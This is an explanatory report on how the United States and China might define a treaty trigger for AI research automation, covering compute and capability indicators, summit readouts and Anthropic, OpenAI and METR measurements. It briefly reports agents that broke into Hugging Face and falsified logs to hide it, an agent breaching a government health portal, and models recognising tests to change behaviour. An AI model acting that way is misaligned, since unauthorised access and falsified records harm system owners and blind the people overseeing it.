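# How rival states bargain over the definition of an AI research automation trigger

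## What a trigger definition has to settle

In an international agreement, a trigger is the event that brings a state's obligations into effect. Researchers and campaigners have proposed agreements of this type for artificial intelligence, and one candidate for the trigger is the moment when AI systems take over the work of AI research. Such an agreement would need both the United States and China, which are at different stages of AI development, so a wording that sounds neutral will usually bind one of them sooner.

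AI research automation means using AI systems to do some or all of the work of designing, coding, running and judging AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into four stages: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. A company might use a system only to suggest hypotheses, or it might hand whole projects to teams of AI systems. There is no natural dividing line between these extremes, so negotiators would have to draw one.

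Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the narrower idea that AI systems build more capable successors, which in turn build further successors. People worry about how fast this could happen, because many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel, day and night, as long as there were machines to run them. Chan and colleagues think some speed-up is plausible but call the evidence for the full loop limited, since scarce computing power and the difficulty of fitting new tools into real work could both slow it. Writers also use the term loosely. The definition in the National Law Review requires that the systems work autonomously and at ever faster speeds. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, allows for systems that improve by improving their own hardware, which need not look like ordinary AI research. According to the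 same study, many decision makers already treat "AI self improvement" as a red line, though they may not all mean the same thing by it.

Two kinds of measurement come up often. One is compute, the processing power and hardware that developers need to build and run AI systems. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The size of a training run, the stage in which a model learns from data, is the total number of these operations. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) as models with systemic risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) explains that regulators like compute because capabilities tend to rise with it and because authorities can detect and count the hardware. The link between compute and capability is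 an observed pattern, though, and may not hold.

The other is the capability evaluation, a test of what a system can do. Scholefield and colleagues describe this as an immature science, in which rewording a question can shift a score considerably. They also report that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability probably lacks it, while a model that passes may still be harmless in practice. But a failed test is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the National Law Review notes, advanced models can sometimes recognise a test and change their behaviour.

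### Why obligations might begin later

Companies already make conditional promises, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, then the developer adds security measures, release controls and real-time monitoring. A treaty would apply the same form to states, and the duties it triggered could be mild or severe. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists, among the options for governments, a limit on how far capabilities may rise within a given period and the means to pause particular research workloads in data centres.

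The South China Morning Post opinion article *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* gives two arguments for a conditional treaty. The first is that each government fears giving the other an advantage if it restrains only itself, and a treaty removes that fear. The second is that nobody knows when dangerous systems will arrive, so a rule that takes effect only when the danger is close imposes little burden if the danger is slow to arrive. Only the second argument is a reason for delay, since the first supports any treaty, including one that takes effect immediately.

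Delay is also risky. The nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory concedes in *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* that one breakthrough could cut the remaining time to a few months of training, so it wants the rules in place beforehand. A reader objected that the proposal left the crucial details for government institutes to work out later, and the reply accepted that when to pause was still undecided.

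Some drafters avoid having to decide whether AI has automated research by setting fixed limits that apply once an agreement is in force. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, takes this approach. According to MIRI's *Summary*, training runs above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring and any training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The drawback is that the limits would immediately bind states that may not yet see any danger.

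### Six choices

A state that prefers to wait has to settle which indicator to use, where to set the threshold, whose systems count, what evidence the parties accept, who declares that the threshold has been crossed, and which parties the obligation then binds.

The indicator is the quantity that the parties watch. A compute trigger measures the computing operations or hardware used. A capability trigger measures what a system can do or how much research it carries out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the American research institute RAND, gives two examples of capability indicators. One is systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and the other is systems that have substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research. The report offers these as signals for planners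 to revise their assumptions, a much less demanding use than triggering a treaty provision. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes measuring the pace of progress instead. Its procedure quantifies AI progress, sets a baseline trend, and checks whether a new model breaks that trend.

The choice of indicator can determine whether a trigger fires. The National Law Review cites one developer's report that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the code it added by May 2026 and led 26 per cent of its internal research tasks by August. A 50 per cent threshold would have been met at that company if it applied to the share of code written by AI, but not if it applied to the share of research tasks led by AI.

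A threshold is the value of the indicator at which the trigger fires. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Any number the parties choose will also become outdated, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Some researchers want revisions every couple of months, and each revision would reopen the negotiation. Thresholds defined in words become outdated in different ways, and they are hard to apply across countries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that set its threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Beijing seems unlikely to accept a standard based on the work of junior staff at a San Francisco company.

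The parties must say whose systems count. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include private and public developers, both civilian and military. Even that leaves gaps. For example, the Existential Risk Observatory's proposal has each state halt unsafe training "within their borders", which could miss a company that rents machines in a third country. The parties would also have to decide whether to judge a country by its most advanced laboratory or by an average.

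Compute and capability triggers differ most in the evidence available to verify them. For compute, inspectors could draw on chip sales records, reports from cloud providers, electricity use, customs data, and satellite or infrared images of data centres. Little of this would show whether people or AI systems are doing the research inside. Chan and colleagues suggest indicators that come closer, such as the number of human researchers, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, but companies hold those figures and may regard them as commercial secrets. Sarma and colleagues judge that outsiders inferring automation from indirect signs would be far less reliable than the laboratories themselves. Even a precise threshold can lack a stated method of measurement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that Anthropic defines a higher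 threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of progress, in fairly exact numerical terms, but faults the company for not indicating how it would measure that acceleration.

A trigger definition has to settle who decides that the threshold has been crossed. Scholefield and colleagues assign AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced systems, to judge models. Because of limits on access and security clearance, an institute may be able to examine closely only the models developed in its own country, so other states would have to trust its findings. MIRI's draft has an executive council, initially just the United States and China, that acts by unanimous consent. If such a council also decided whether a trigger had been met, the state about to come under the obligation could veto the decision.

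Finally, a trigger definition has to settle whom the declaration binds. Under separate activation, the agreement binds each state only when that state crosses the threshold, while under joint activation it binds all parties as soon as any one of them crosses. Proposals are not always clear about which they use. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* has all signatories halt unsafe training once AI in general comes too close to loss of control, which amounts to joint activation. The fuller treaty proposal by Scholefield and colleagues is closer to separate activation, because it has states pause development of a particular model that the institutes find too risky. A treaty could even bind the leading state almost alone. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work,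 China threatens war, and the two governments agree that China may verify that American development is moving slowly, with little monitoring of China in return.

### Two imaginary states

Suppose that AI systems do 40 per cent of the research work at Astria's most automated laboratory and 20 per cent at Borea's. Astria's share rises by 10 percentage points a year and Borea's by 20, so Borea is catching up. The obligation is a freeze, under which a state may not let its share rise further.

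In the opening draft, the indicator is the share of research work that AI does at a state's most automated laboratory, and the threshold is 50 per cent. All laboratories count, and inspectors may read their internal records. A joint commission declares when a state has crossed the threshold, and the treaty then binds only that state. Astria reaches 50 per cent after one year and Borea after a year and a half, so the treaty binds Astria, the leader, first. The table changes one of these choices at a time.

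| Choice changed | Added fact about the two states | Astria bound after | Borea bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (opening draft) | None | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| Indicator: largest training run, with the line at 10²⁷ FLOP | Borea's methods are less efficient, so it trains with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP against Astria's 3 × 10²⁶; both double yearly | 1.7 years | 0.7 years |
| Threshold: 80 per cent | None | 4 years | 3 years |
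| Systems: private laboratories only | Astria's leading laboratory belongs to its army; its best private one stands at 20 per cent and gains 10 points a year. Borea's leader is private | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Evidence: published figures only | Astria's laboratories publish a year late, Borea's at once | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Declaration: each state reports on itself | Astria stalls for a year, Borea reports promptly | 2 years | 1.5 years |
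| Parties bound: joint activation | None | 1 year | 1 year |

Five of the six changes put Borea first, and the sixth, joint activation, binds both states on the same day. Some of these reversals depend on the added facts, which is realistic enough, since negotiators would look for such facts about each other. The reversal in the threshold row depends on Borea's share rising faster. If both shares rose at the same rate, a higher threshold would delay both dates without changing their order.

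The form of activation also affects the gap between the states. With separate activation, Astria stays at 50 per cent from the end of the first year, and Borea catches up over the next six months. Joint activation freezes Borea at 40 per cent, which preserves Astria's ten-point lead. A leader that cared mainly about its lead would therefore want joint activation, even though it sounds like the more equal rule, and the follower would want separate activation.

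### The evidence on a bargain nobody has struck

As of December 2026 the United States and China have no agreement of this kind, and no known public text shows either government proposing one. Their autumn summits produced a channel for AI incidents and a date for further talks, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the two countries also reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which appeared in no written statement. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Any account of how they would bargain over a trigger has to rely on indirect evidence.

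Official statements, such as President Trump's claim in September that the United States led China by at least a year, show what a government wants others to hear but not what it would accept in private. Measurements of chips, training runs and test scores give a rough idea of where each country's visible systems stand, but they don't cover what laboratories keep secret. Formal models of bargaining can show which deals would hold if the parties knew and wanted certain things, but not whether Washington and Beijing do. A reader can check whether the clauses of a draft text such as MIRI's fit together, but not whether a state would sign it. Historical cases, from nuclear weapons to the ozone layer, record what governments did when a definition favoured one side, but missiles and industrial chemicals are easier to measure than the share of a laboratory's thinking done by machines.

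## What the United States and China have said and agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, and their presidents have discussed it at several summits since. Most of the evidence about what they agreed comes from readouts, the summaries that governments publish after a meeting. Each side writes its own, so a commitment that appears in both readouts is much better supported than one that appears in only one.

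### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

The United States and China first held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The American delegation raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its technology. They issued no joint statement.

Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in their readouts. It is still the clearest statement on AI that the two countries have made together, since it names one type of weapon and one decision. The promise was probably easy to make, because neither government had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles and it restricts the leader in AI no more than the follower. A limit on AI research automation would be harder to agree on because it would interrupt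 work that laboratories are already doing, and it would probably constrain one country before the other.

A few days after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Answering a question at a daily briefing, Guo described the dialogue's purpose only as promoting AI and improving its governance. The two governments also adopted a common phrase for their relationship, "strategic stability", but Liu found in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) that they meant different things by it, with Washington advertising a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine.

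By July, preparations for a September summit in Washington were public. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property to head the agenda. Chinese state media and commentators said the United States was interested in talks because it feared it was losing the AI race. They cited partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries at an AI conference in Shanghai. If each side reads the other's proposals as a sign of weakness, neither has much reason to suggest a trigger first.

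### The September incident channel

The two governments' trade teams settled the AI items in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* summarised a Chinese commerce ministry statement that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would set up an AI dialogue within their existing trade consultations. The ministry said they had already held a first session, on the risks and benefits of AI, and would hold the next by the end of November. Under this arrangement, the officials who negotiate tariffs and farm purchases also handle AI. That may make it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on something else, though trade consultations are an odd setting for working out how to measure a laboratory's research.

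After the summit, the White House published a fact sheet whose main points, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), were a communication channel for AI incidents, a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a further exchange by November. Both governments announced the channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. China's statement was one page long and gave few specifics, according to *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh, but it did include a memorandum on preventing crises between the two armed forces. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" for the dialogue, but Chinese officials continued to call it an AI dialogue.

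The idea for the channel seems to have come from the United States, which proposed in the preparatory talks that the two countries set up a mechanism for notifying each other of significant AI incidents and increase transparency. The published results include the channel, but the reported terms contain no commitment to transparency.

The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that a foreign journalist told Guo at a press conference on 28 September that the result looked more American than Chinese. The journalist said China had long argued for a broad multilateral approach with ethical guidelines and procedures for human control, whereas the United States preferred something limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties. Guo did not dispute the comparison. He repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance and said that China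 was also willing to talk to the United States. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* quotes him as calling the bilateral dialogue an "important pathway". Beijing therefore accepted a narrow arrangement with one country while maintaining its public preference for a broad one with everybody. Anyone predicting how China would bargain from its stated position alone would have expected it to refuse.

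The two governments also have to decide what triggers use of the channel, meaning which incidents one must report to the other. VOA asked several American specialists what the rule might be. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely candidate was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that did grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forced a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

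These rules would apply differently to a real case. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide it. Triolo's rule would require a notification, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. Kyle Chan's rule might not, unless the damage proved costly. The incident fits Sisson's category of unexpected behaviour during research quite well. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals. Triolo's rule would not cover that breach, because the portal was in neither the United States nor China.

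Reporting an incident is a lighter duty than halting research, but defining a reportable incident already raises several of the problems that defining a research automation trigger would. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents, since otherwise it might have nothing to pass on. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and both would probably need technical staff to apply it. He also thought the channel would last only if both sides could protect the sensitive information in the reports.

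The channel still did not work by mid-November. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Neither government has published a threshold for notification.

### Shenzhen and after

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next summit to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest item in the official record to a capability trigger, because two states cannot apply such a trigger without some agreement on how to test. But comparing methods falls well short of adopting a common test, and Bessent told the same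 audience to have no illusions about the differences between the countries.

Four days before the summit, the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. When asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the sector.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Over two days, they and their officials gave several accounts of the meeting that are hard to reconcile.

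The official Chinese readout is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (杨 and 王, 2026). In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI security risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. The readout presents this as something Xi urged, not something both men accepted. The agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Although only one government wrote the readout, it uses a different term for AI in each president's remarks. Xi's remarks use the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, while the summary of Trump's remarks, which offers cooperation on farm products, energy and AI, uses a translation of "super intelligence".

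At the APEC leaders' meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), arguing that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). But the same day he told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least some minimal limits. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, Trump replied that they had not discussed definitions. A Hong Kong report by 張 (2026), *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, describes the exchange.

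The next day, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi, "the two of us", would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American public radio network NPR, noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. In September, when he agreed to the incident channel, Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The report connects his change of position with a run of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't show that the outages changed his mind.

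Trump's rejection of global rules may be consistent with his announcement of joint guardrails. At APEC he objected to regulation by the world at large, and a deal between two governments would not need a global body. A bilateral trigger would therefore be compatible with both statements, although he gave no sign in either that he wants one.

Also on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He also gave a narrower version that covered only major military actions. He counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Both versions go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

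The evidence for the agreement is weaker than in 2024, though. Volny.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account contains no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether enough human involvement would mean a commander approving a whole operation or confirming every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi may have accepted the rule in the meeting and his officials may have preferred not to publish it, or Bessent may have interpreted Xi's general remark about human control generously.

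Trump and Xi were due to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), published shortly beforehand, described a dispute over Chinese regulations, American complaints about supplies of rare earths, and a trade truce that would run out on 10 January 2027. It did not mention AI. With the truce about to expire, the presidents would have had to divide their attention between trade and the guardrails.

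### The dangers that each government names

Xi spoke to Trump at the White House in September of a responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control", and he made the same point to him in Shenzhen. Chinese documents written for a domestic audience go further. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a September 2025 guidance document from China's cybersecurity standards body, warns about systems that escape human control and grades risks by a system's use, capability and scale of deployment. Version 3.0 names recursive self-improvement. China's security minister published an article on AI risks in September 2026. In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, carried one on an "intelligence explosion", the idea that self-improving systems could advance extremely fast.

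These texts show that Chinese officials and Party writers know the argument behind a research automation trigger, so American negotiators would not have to start by explaining it. The texts leave it unclear whether Beijing would accept one, because the framework is guidance rather than law, and an article in a Party journal can raise a subject for discussion without committing the government to anything.

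Whether humans remain in control is also a poor measure of how much research is automated. Suppose AI systems do 95 per cent of a laboratory's research while a human manager approves each project. The laboratory could claim that humans remain in control even if it had far exceeded a threshold based on AI's share of the research. A government that wanted to sound cautious without slowing its laboratories might well prefer to talk about human control.

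Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, has described two dangers, the first of which is losing the race. The headline of Seth (2026) gives his view in June: *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported his warning in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won. Even while praising the military understanding on CNBC, he argued that a lasting American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using against computer systems.

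The other danger Bessent raised is losing control of the technology. He suggested in September that the dialogue could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China could probably agree to discuss both, since neither depends on which country is ahead.

A research automation trigger would bring Bessent's two concerns into conflict. Slowing the most automated laboratories might reduce the risk of losing control, but if those laboratories were American, it would also let China catch up. If Bessent means what he says about the race, he should resist any wording that binds the United States first, even if he takes the risk of losing control seriously. He would have much less reason to resist a trigger that binds both countries at once, because it would preserve the American lead.

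The American proposals also focus on the release of a model. An executive order of June 2026 deals with access to models before their release, and the exchange on testing that Bessent expected in Shenzhen was about the same stage. Testing at this stage is a sensible way to check whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, because release gives outsiders access to it. It is poorly suited to research automation, because a company could use a model for its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. A rule tied to release might therefore take effect only after the event it was meant to catch.

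### Public positions and private terms

Much about the joint guardrails remains undecided. Trump's phrase "the two of us" suggests that they would cover both countries, but leaves unclear whether they would take effect in both on the same day. Nobody has named an indicator, a threshold, a method of checking or a body that would decide whether a state had crossed the threshold. According to Trump, the presidents did not get as far as definitions. Chinese officials have not said publicly how they would recognise a loss of human control in American laboratories.

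Some of this vagueness may be because the governments have not yet decided what they want. On the American side, Bessent has taken a harder line on China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has favoured selling it American chips, and Trump has acknowledged both views. Bessent played down the difference after Shenzhen and said everyone was committed to the president's instructions. But if those instructions change, as they did on guardrails between September and November, a statement by any one official is a poor guide to what the United States would sign.

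Even a government with settled aims has reasons to hide them. If Washington announced that it would accept a threshold of 50 per cent automation, Beijing could treat 50 as the starting point and ask for 40. A public refusal can be equally misleading, because a government may refuse in order to win larger concessions. The statements also had different audiences. Trump was speaking to foreign leaders when he rejected global rules and to American reporters when he announced guardrails, and Xinhua wrote its readout largely for Chinese readers. Neither Trump nor Xinhua had to say what their government would give up in return.

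Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He said the United States has an advantage in AI, but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. He may be right, although Trump went further two months later, at least in words. A better test would be whether the incident channel starts to work with an agreed notification threshold. The two governments would have to settle a definition and then report incidents that meet it, even embarrassing ones.

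## Compute and capability data, and which state each trigger would bind first

Neither government has named an indicator for a research automation trigger. Laws, company policies and research papers contain several candidates, most of which now have measured values. Nearly all the detailed measurements come from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. No comparable figures from a Chinese laboratory are known, so any claim about which state a trigger would bind first combines American data with assumptions about China.

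### Compute thresholds in laws and proposals

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a compute threshold as a way to identify models that may deserve closer scrutiny, such as reporting and evaluations. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in 2023 and Trump revoked in 2025, required American developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same threshold and counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning toward the total. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, while some proposals for stricter limits go up to 10²⁷. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on both the Californian and the European definitions, which suggests a company can work with two sets of rules at once.

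Under these laws, developers that cross the threshold mainly face paperwork and tests. A treaty that required a state to stop at the same threshold would make crossing it far more consequential, so a developer at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have a strong reason to stay below it.

Training compute also misses much of what happens when AI does research. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Running those agents takes a lot of hardware but does not make any single training run larger.

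A trigger based on total research compute would count all the computing that goes into developing AI, including small experiments and the agents that run them. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how a company divides its compute between activities, since automation could shift compute towards running models internally. Companies would first have to build systems that classify each use of compute. Negotiators would also have to choose whether to total compute by laboratory or by country, because a country with ten medium-sized laboratories could cross a national threshold before a country with one very large laboratory.

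Some proposals combine compute limits with rules about how developers use their models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of American proposals from August 2026, defines pacing as controlling when developers build AIs above a specified capability level. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that the proposed tools include compute caps for capabilities research and a mandatory wait before a developer may use a new model for AI research. The wait would slow self-improvement without anyone having to measure how automated the research is.

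### Measures of automated research

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a time horizon for each model, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that the model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, about the most METR could measure without writing new tasks. Sarma and colleagues gave software projects lasting several weeks as an example of a signal for planners, but METR's existing test could not have detected that signal.

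One clear advantage of time horizons for a treaty is that a tester can give the same tasks to an American and a Chinese model. Chan and colleagues also rate tests of research ability as highly feasible. But real research has vaguer goals than a test and needs more coordination between projects, so a rising score shows that automation is getting closer but not how close it is.

The share of research that AI leads is a more direct measure. Anthropic rates its research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude had reached AL4 for 26 per cent of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above,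 and no measured area had reached AL5. A treaty with a 50 per cent threshold would therefore already bind Anthropic if it counted work at AL3, but not if it counted only work at AL4.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the industry has no standard way to measure such a share, and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries its own risk. A state close to a threshold would be very unlikely to let its rival's models do the evaluation.

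OpenAI reports a different measure, and in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). Agents would have supplied about three quarters of the effort if the two kinds of workday were equivalent, but they probably are not. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents also rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary. Because Anthropic's 26 per cent and OpenAI's roughly 75 per cent measure different things, they don't show which company has automated more of its research. Comparing an American company with a Chinese one would be harder still.

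Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed levels at which these metrics would trigger limits. They would base the trigger on human understanding. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research, and the work would stop if those people could not explain it without AI help. This would catch a manager who approves projects without understanding them, but it would require foreign auditors, or auditors whom both states trusted, to interview researchers about their most valuable work. They also quote a researcher who doubted red lines in general, arguing that making a line more concrete moves it further from the danger people worry about.

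### Has progress doubled in pace?

A trigger could depend on how fast AI improves, regardless of who does the work. Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of progress works this way, and the company's August 2026 risk report discussed whether the pace had doubled. The report stated that AI had made research significantly faster but, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration in the same month that Claude led 26 per cent of its research.

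OpenAI set a higher bar in the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. One sign that AI self-improvement had reached the "critical" level was producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. A treaty trigger that copied Anthropic's factor of two would fire long before one that copied OpenAI's factor of five.

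Large gains in staff productivity can produce much smaller gains in the pace of research, because experiments still need time and computing power. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The figure came from interviews and informal polls. In May, METR (2026) had judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

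Researchers also disagree about how much productivity gains speed up overall progress. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that making labour about five times faster would double the pace. Anthropic had estimated that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the one it observed, which Redwood reads as about 40-fold. A treaty based on staff productivity would have to set a threshold between 5 and 40 times with very little evidence to guide the choice.

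Better evidence came in November from METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

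The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether it had depends on what the threshold compares. METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, while Anthropic's August statement compared research with AI to research without it. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that share applies to the rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone brought the pace to only about 1.7 times that rate.

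*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August report put its central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic was not subject to a treaty at the time. A company whose government would have to halt research at a factor of two would have a much stronger reason to report 1.97 as "less than two".

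Negotiators could remove some of this argument by fixing the data, the comparison period and the statistic in advance. For example, METR's main estimate would have set off a trigger that fired once the lower end of the confidence interval passed 1.25. Negotiators could also combine indicators. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, ranging from test scores to lists of actions that AI systems may take without human approval, and think they work best together because no single one tracks automation perfectly. But the treaty would then have to specify how to combine them. The latest figures from Anthropic would not meet a trigger that required both a doubled pace and AI leadership of half the research, but they might meet one that required only one of the two.

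### OpenAI's proposal for shared measures

In September 2026 OpenAI asked governments to agree on measures of this kind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for common ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and for shared "safety bars" that would determine when and how development should slow or stop. He wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that developers should not pursue it until they can do so safely.

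According to the Greek outlet Infocom, OpenAI envisions international standards for frontier AI companies that would include shared measures of progress towards RSI and human oversight rules that would set off an immediate review. National governments would decide whether to write the standards into law. OpenAI does not intend them as a system for licensing or approving models.

The proposal comes closer to a research automation trigger than anything either government has said in public, but neither text gives a number at which development should slow. The proposal would also leave China out at first. OpenAI would build the standards through a network of AI safety institutes, and Infocom's list of ten countries with such bodies includes Britain, India, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Beijing could join later, but by then American companies and friendly governments would have chosen the measures.

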